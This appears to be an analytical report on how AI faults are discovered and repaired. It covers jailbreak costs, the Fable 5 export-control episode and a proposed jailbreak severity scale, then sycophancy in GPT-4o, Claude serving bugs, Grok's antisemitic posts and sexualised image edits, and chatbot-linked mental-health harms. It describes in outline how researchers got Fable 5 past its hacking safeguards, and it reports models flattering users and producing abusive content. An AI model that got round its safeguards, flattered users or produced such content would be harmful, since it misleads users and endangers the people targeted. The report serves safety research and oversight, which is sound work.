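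Fable 5 seems to have ended AISI's run of successes, at least at launch. AISI and other groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model before its release, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a universal jailbreak for its hacking safeguards. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually.

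### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, built a program that recombines the parts automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under the same conditions. The estimates assume that the attacker uses this program, and were published on 29 July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

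| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

The most expensive model to jailbreak costs at least 240 times as much to break as the cheapest. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models, some built from parts that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. It argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will try another, so the weakest model within reach matters most. This is convincing for tasks that all four models can do. It is less convincing for tasks that only the most capable model can do, because breaking Grok 4.5 would not help an attacker who needs Fable 5.

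The $14,000 figure is a lower limit from a test that found nothing, much as a clean software test gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. It applies only to FAR.AI's program and the attacks it tried, and the researchers held some attacks back. They expect a skilled person who learns from each failure to do better. For some models, such expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even if a jailbreak did cost $14,000, that would deter casual attackers but not a criminal gang or an intelligence service.

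Later tests of the four companies' products were less reassuring. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four chatbots refused at first but then supplied information that GAO judged viable for planning attacks. GAO ran only four tests, across two scenarios, to see whether a determined person could get something useful. A model can fail such a test without having a universal jailbreak as FAR.AI defines it.

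The hacking abilities that safeguards are meant to block have meanwhile grown. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described trials in which both OpenAI models broke into a realistic company network that had no planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the trials, so the result suggests what someone with a universal jailbreak for hacking might gain, but not what an ordinary user could do.

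### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 began with the Amazon researchers. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but responded to a request that a programmer defending the code might make. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

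The American government learned of the report within three days of the launch. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order barred access for anyone abroad and for foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

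The government had two connected worries. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) presents both sides' accounts and notes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In July, a senior Commerce official told Congress that the government based the decision on its own risk assessment, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

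Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the Amazon work, it found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack. The company warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

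Fable 5's safeguards did fail, because somebody got the model to do work they were meant to block, though this particular failure was harmless if Anthropic's comparison is right. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, which was a reasonable way to test whether the safeguards would hold. But neither their test nor Anthropic's comparison could show whether the same approach would also bring out the rare abilities that set Fable 5 apart from weaker models. The worst that the jailbreak could do therefore remained unknown, though the thousands of hours of red-teaming gave some reason to doubt that it would do much.

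Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. If one attempt in 100 still got through, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and making that many attempts might also attract attention. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. This partly supports Moussouris's warning that nobody could block this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders.

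The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording lets him credit the new safeguards without conceding that the order was a mistake.

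| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | 0 |
| 12 June | Export controls; both models withdrawn | 3 |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 | 17 |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new classifier | 22 |

The discovery delay was therefore at most three days, and the repair delay was about 19 days. Nobody could use the jailbreak during those 19 days because the model was unavailable. A developer can cut off all access to a model only if the model is hosted. Customers also lost a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. These customers included defenders who had been using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

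### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. In response, Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies have long used to rate security flaws. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, and a jailbreak's level depends on four separate scores.

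| Score | What it measures | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | One method works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn it into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn of it | It is already public |

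The scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional level. People can then raise it, for example if the jailbreak can't be fixed quickly or has already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in common software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

To illustrate this rule, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j library. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero. The rule is sensible because a jailbreak adds to the danger only if attackers couldn't already do the same thing another way. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable 5, and on its own account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0.

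It is hard to decide what counts as a tool attackers already have. If a $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 counts, then one poorly defended model lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in every other model, and each company has less reason to fix its own. It also matters who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but contest how serious they are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies. A researcher who reports a software flaw under coordinated disclosure can set a deadline for publication. For jailbreaks, Gleave and his co-authors found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered any concrete way to report one.

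Anthropic has promised to start work on the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how serious they are. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Models that nobody can patch

None of this helps much with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. Someone who has downloaded one can run it without the classifiers and cheaply remove the training that makes it refuse. How long a jailbreak takes to find hardly matters, because the user can remove the safeguards instead of searching for a prompt that gets past them.

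The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want dangerous answers will keep the old one. AISI sees early evidence that developers could prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing certain harmful material before training, but it is unclear how well this works in practice or how much useful knowledge the model would lose.

Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on hosted models are useful. AISI's trends report estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A new ability that a company guards successfully today may therefore be available without any safeguards within a year. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", when defenders can use the ability to prepare before attackers can easily get it. A universal jailbreak that stays secret for three months could use up much of that time.

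## AI faults that users noticed within days or weeks

Ordinary users are the first to see faults that appear in answers to ordinary questions, whereas finding a jailbreak takes someone who is trying to get past a model's safeguards. In the cases below, all from 2025 and 2026, the provider took its first effective step between 16 hours and about a month after the fault went live.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

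On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model, and finished on Friday. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

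ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By late April 2025, people were sending about two billion consumer messages a day, assuming steady percentage growth between the counts that Chatterji and colleagues give for June 2024 and June 2025. At that rate, they sent four or five billion messages between the end of the rollout and the prompt change, some of them to other models.

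OpenAI traces the problem to the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

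Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, so they missed a fault that was common, unlike the one-in-a-million failures that testers miss because they run too few queries. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the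 same kind of data that had helped to make it flattering. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

The best warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good numbers and launched the model. It now calls that the wrong decision and has promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It's hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time, since OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine.

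### Three bugs that made Claude worse

Sycophancy affected GPT-4o everywhere at once. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes intermittent faults in the systems that run its Claude models, while the models themselves did not change.

The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer texts, and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A person's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming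 tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting made some models produce stray words, such as Thai in the middle of an English answer. New code for choosing each next word also triggered a hidden bug in the software that translates programs for Google's chips. Claude picks each word at random from the most probable candidates, and this bug sometimes removed the most probable one. As a result, the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

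Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Suppose, to illustrate with invented numbers, that 2% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones draw a complaint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.06%, which would be too small a change to notice in a service whose complaints vary by a tenth from day to day. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 3.3%, which would be noticeable. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August, but didn't immediately connect them with a server change that looked routine.

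Anthropic's own tests missed the decline in Claude's performance, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported, so examples were hard to find.

Anthropic began fixing the misrouting on 4 September. By 16 September, the fix had reached its own platforms and Google's cloud service, but had not yet fully reached Amazon's. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), confirmed two of the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began. The notice dates the word-choice bug from 26 August to 5 September, but according to the postmortem, Anthropic began reversing it on 4 September and found it in another model, Opus 3, more than a week later.

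### More trouble with Claude Code in 2026

The following spring, users again complained for weeks that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its programming tool and related products.

| Change | Start (2026) | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
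| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose, to shorten long waits, and told users about it. It reversed the change when they said they would rather wait. The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning so it can look up why it made an earlier edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, but the deletion repeated at every turn and Claude became forgetful. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. The company needed more than a week to find the cause, even with users complaining.

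Anthropic tested the instruction to write shorter answers internally for several weeks and saw no sign of harm. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. Detecting such a small drop takes a lot of testing. If a model passes 70% of tasks and a new version passes 67%, each version needs to be tested on roughly 1,900 separate tasks before the gap is twice the difference that chance typically produces. With 100 tasks each, chance alone typically produces a gap of six or seven points.

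After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to test its live systems continuously. In 2026 it could immediately rule out the servers that run its models, which may mean the new checks worked. Those checks would not have found the 2026 faults, which were in the product built around the model.

Claude Code saves a record of its sessions, and one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of these files, containing 234,760 actions by the tool. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found Claude reasoning less and doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Her evidence was better than most users' because her old files gave her a baseline of normal behaviour, so she didn't have to rely on memory.

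### Grok's antisemitic posts

A fault in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was easy to notice. Grok answers people's posts in public on X, Musk's social network. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code behind Grok's account and accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Much of that period was night in America, and the shutdown would have come at about 3 pm on 8 July.

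Just after 6 pm, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported a statement from Grok's account that xAI was removing the posts. The statement credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company spot such problems quickly.

Explaining the fault took longer than noticing it. On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company later blamed the discarded instructions and said it had removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. If he was right, removing the code stopped the behaviour but left part of its cause in place.

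### Grok's edited photographs

xAI's next scandal is harder to date, because Grok could do the harmful thing months before most people heard about it. In May 2025, Gizmodo described people on X replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to remove their clothes. Grok refused to make the women entirely nude but posted pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis. In August, watchdog groups warned xAI in a letter that it was one small step away from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", as The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) recounts.

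*Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 24 December Musk announced a feature that let X users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

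The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated just over three million images, about 23,000 of them showing children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

The complaints started within days, and Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January, with a laughing emoji. X issued its first official statement the next day. In it, the company blamed users and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The first restriction limited image creation on X to paying customers. Conger and colleagues date it to 8 January, while Nolan (2026) reports an announcement on Friday 9 January. Time zones may explain the difference. If the images came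 at a steady rate, about 1.2 million of the 1.8 million appeared after 2 January.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok's separate app and website went on producing such images. Over the next two days, nine Reuters journalists made 55 requests to Grok using photographs of themselves and one another, and got sexualised images from 45 of them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, the day after the announcement.

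Regulators also noticed quickly, but have been slow to reach a decision. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. In October it was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not resolved it by December. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk in one of them.

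If a fault is discovered when someone able to act recognizes it, this one was discovered before the December feature existed, because the watchdog groups warned xAI of the danger in August. The repair delay was at least five months, counting from their letter. The first restriction came about a week after Musk's emoji and did not fully fix the fault.

### What made discovery fast or slow

The table counts days from the start of each fault. It can't include faults that users never noticed, so it overstates how well users detect them.

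| Fault | Reach | First complaints | Provider recognises it | First mitigation | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Full rollout by day 1 | By day 3 | Day 3 | Day 3 | About day 5 |
| Claude's misrouting | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Early August, within days | Late August, after about 3 weeks | Day 30 | Day 42, later on Amazon |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Grok's public account on X | Within 16 hours | Within 16 hours | 16 hours | No date given |
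| Grok's photo editing | Open to X users generally | About day 5 | Day 9 | Day 15 or 16 | Incomplete on day 23 |

A reader can tell from one antisemitic post that something is wrong, but not from one mediocre answer by Claude, because a model that is working properly gives those too. The other Claude bugs partly fit this pattern. Stray foreign words lasted three days in the Opus models and eight in Sonnet 4, while the misrouting went on for 30 days before Anthropic began fixing it. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) mentions an earlier notice of a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1, probably the one that produced the stray words. However, Anthropic may have caught the stray words sooner because it began investigating in late August, around the time they appeared.

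Flattery is harder to notice in a single reply because it can pass for politeness. ChatGPT's users could compare the update with the version they had used the week before, and they all received it within a day or so. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to notice the difference from the answers. If a dozen small updates had added the same amount of flattery, users might have got used to it. Psychological harm from months of such conversations takes even longer to become apparent.

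Grok's account on X also showed its failures publicly. Reporters could count the images without xAI's help by using a company that collects posts on X. Nobody outside xAI can make a similar count for Grok's app, where people generate images in private. But public posting was also a large part of the harm to the women in the pictures.

How fast a provider repairs a known fault depends a good deal on whether it wants to act. xAI disabled Grok within 16 hours in July, so it could presumably have switched off image editing about as fast in January. Other companies have since dropped troublesome features sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week. X had a reason to hesitate. On 6 January, while the images were still appearing in large numbers, its head of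 product announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history.

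## Harms that took months or years to recognise

*Latent harm* appears, or can be linked to its cause, only long after the use that caused it. For example, ChatGPT's users could see GPT-4o's flattery in its answers. If months of flattery also made some of them ill, no single answer would show it, and the illness would look much like illnesses people had before chatbots existed. People may not discover latent harm any sooner when a product has many users.

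Some harms take longer to recognise because they build up with repeated use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. A tester who checks replies one at a time could pass every reply in such a conversation.

Users report almost none of these harms, so q, the share of failures reported in the model of failures before repair (m/q + upL), is close to zero. People who are losing touch with reality are poorly placed to report it, and may keep the details from their doctors. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some mention using a chatbot but not what they told it. Dependence is hard to see while the product is working. When the companion service Character.AI went down on 10 June, AISI counted more than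 30 times the usual hourly number of posts in a forum for its users. Many posts made during outages described anxiety, restlessness and other signs of withdrawal.

### Detecting a small rise in a common illness

Suppose 1% of people develop an illness in a given year, and using a product raises the risk to 1.1%. Among 100 million users, the product would cause 100,000 cases on top of the million that would have happened anyway. A doctor who sees one of these 1.1 million patients can't tell whether the product caused the illness, and the odds are ten to one that it didn't.

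Researchers can detect the rise only by comparing a large group of users with a similar group of non-users. If p is the usual risk and d is the increase they want to detect, each group needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

people. The formula comes from the size of chance differences. Two groups of n people with the same true risk will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real increase (80% *power*) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For this, d has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

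| Risk rises from 1% to | People needed in each group | Extra cases a year among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.5% | 6,300 | 500,000 |
| 1.1% | 158,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.01% | 15.8 million | 10,000 |

These figures use 1% for p throughout, so the group sizes for the larger rises are somewhat too small. Because d is squared, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people.

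A rare illness is much easier to link to its cause than a common one. In 1961, doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects after seeing small clusters of cases, because the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare. If it had caused the same number of heart attacks among elderly patients, probably nobody would have noticed.

Researchers can easily find 158,000 users of a product that has a billion, but finding similar non-users is harder. If 99% of a country's adults use a product, the remaining 1% may still be numerous, but many will be very old, very poor, seriously ill or opposed to technology, so their health would differ from that of users even if the product had no effect. Researchers can compare the population before and after the product arrived, but other things will have changed too. They can also compare heavy users with light ones, but some people may use the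 product heavily because they are ill. The best time to measure a product's effects is while similar people are still divided between users and non-users, and fast growth shortens that period.

### What happens with medicines

Latent harm can go unnoticed even in medicines, where it should be relatively easy to find because makers must run trials before selling them and doctors record who takes them. Most of the trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 1,000 patients has could still affect up to 3 in 1,000 people.

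Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) gives their results. By February 2017, 32% of the medicines had had at least one safety event. There were 123 events in total: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years.

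That median leaves out problems that had not surfaced by 2017, just as the lifetimes of known software flaws leave out undiscovered ones. An older study with longer follow-up, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings came within the first seven years. These are the dates when the regulator acted, and someone may have suspected the problem much earlier.

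More recent figures for certain cancer drugs appear to show shorter delays. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. But this study also counted ordinary new label warnings, which made up most of the actions.

The harm from the painkiller Vioxx stayed in dispute after the first good evidence of it. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. In 2000, its maker, Merck, published a trial with about 4,000 people in each group. Of those taking Vioxx, 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right.

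A trial meant to test whether the painkiller Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people for up to three years. Of those taking Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Heart attacks are common enough that no doctor could have detected this increase from their own patients alone. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

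The harm from Vioxx took about a year and a half to discover if the first trial counts, and more than five years if only the second does. Chatbots have not been studied in a trial like the second, which was long and had a proper comparison group.

### Chatbots and mental health

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He has been hearing from users and especially their relatives since that year, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Still, as late as October 2025, a review in Psychiatric Times (2025) reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms.

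Published case reports came later. In *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. A single case can suggest that a chatbot contributed, but it can't show whether the psychosis would have developed without the chatbot.

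Lawsuits brought the subject to wider attention. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her teenage son. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that its systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can still make things worse for someone already at risk. By February 2026, a San Francisco judge had grouped 13 such cases against OpenAI for joint handling, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused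 suicides* (2026).

### What OpenAI's estimates measure

On 27 October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025). It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Based on about 800 million weekly users, The Decoder calculated that this was roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, which overlap with the first and with each other.

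These numbers measure *prevalence*, the share of users who show a problem whatever its cause, though they are often read as a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. Some people in any large population are suicidal. In the US government's 2022 survey on drug use and health, about 1.5% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each period of planning lasted five weeks, about 0.14% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week. That is close to OpenAI's figure, though not everyone who is planning suicide will tell a chatbot. OpenAI's figure is therefore equally compatible with ChatGPT causing no suicidal planning and with ChatGPT causing a good deal among some users while preventing it among others.

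The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI warns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector correctly flags 4 of them but wrongly flags 3 other users. The estimated rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.05%, and three of the seven flagged users would have shown no such signs.

OpenAI could measure the chatbot's behaviour more directly. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, its automated test rated 27% of replies from the August version of GPT-5 as acceptable, and 92% from the October version. A provider can measure an improvement like this quickly, but finding out whether better replies prevent illness takes much longer, and OpenAI's test can't show that. The company didn't add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release safety tests until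 the October update.

### Looking for cases in medical records

Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes about 126 patients. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that his group is "only seeing the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only cases that staff had written down. He also thinks part of the rise in cases over time comes from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

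A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee covered 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 28 patients (0.013%) with psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones. For 61% of the 28 patients, this was their first episode of psychosis. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, mentions another 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI had been neutral.

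The Vanderbilt researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and link this to the model's flattery. The timing is weak evidence for that link because ChatGPT use was growing so fast. Linear interpolation between OpenAI's published weekly user counts suggests that about 90% of ChatGPT use in the study period came after the release, so about 25 of the 28 cases would be expected after it even if the risk per user had never changed.

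*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Relatives and other observers reported a loss of insight more often than the affected people did, by 38 percentage points, which is one reason to expect few reports from users themselves. Because the sample was self-selected, it can't show how common such harm is or prove its cause.

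In most of the accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That period starts with the GPT-4o sycophancy update, but Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain the timing. The support group opened its form in August 2025, so people may simply have reported recent events.

OpenAI has its users' chat logs but not their medical records, and hospitals seldom have their patients' chat logs. Researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare chat logs with medical records for patients with mental illness (UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*).

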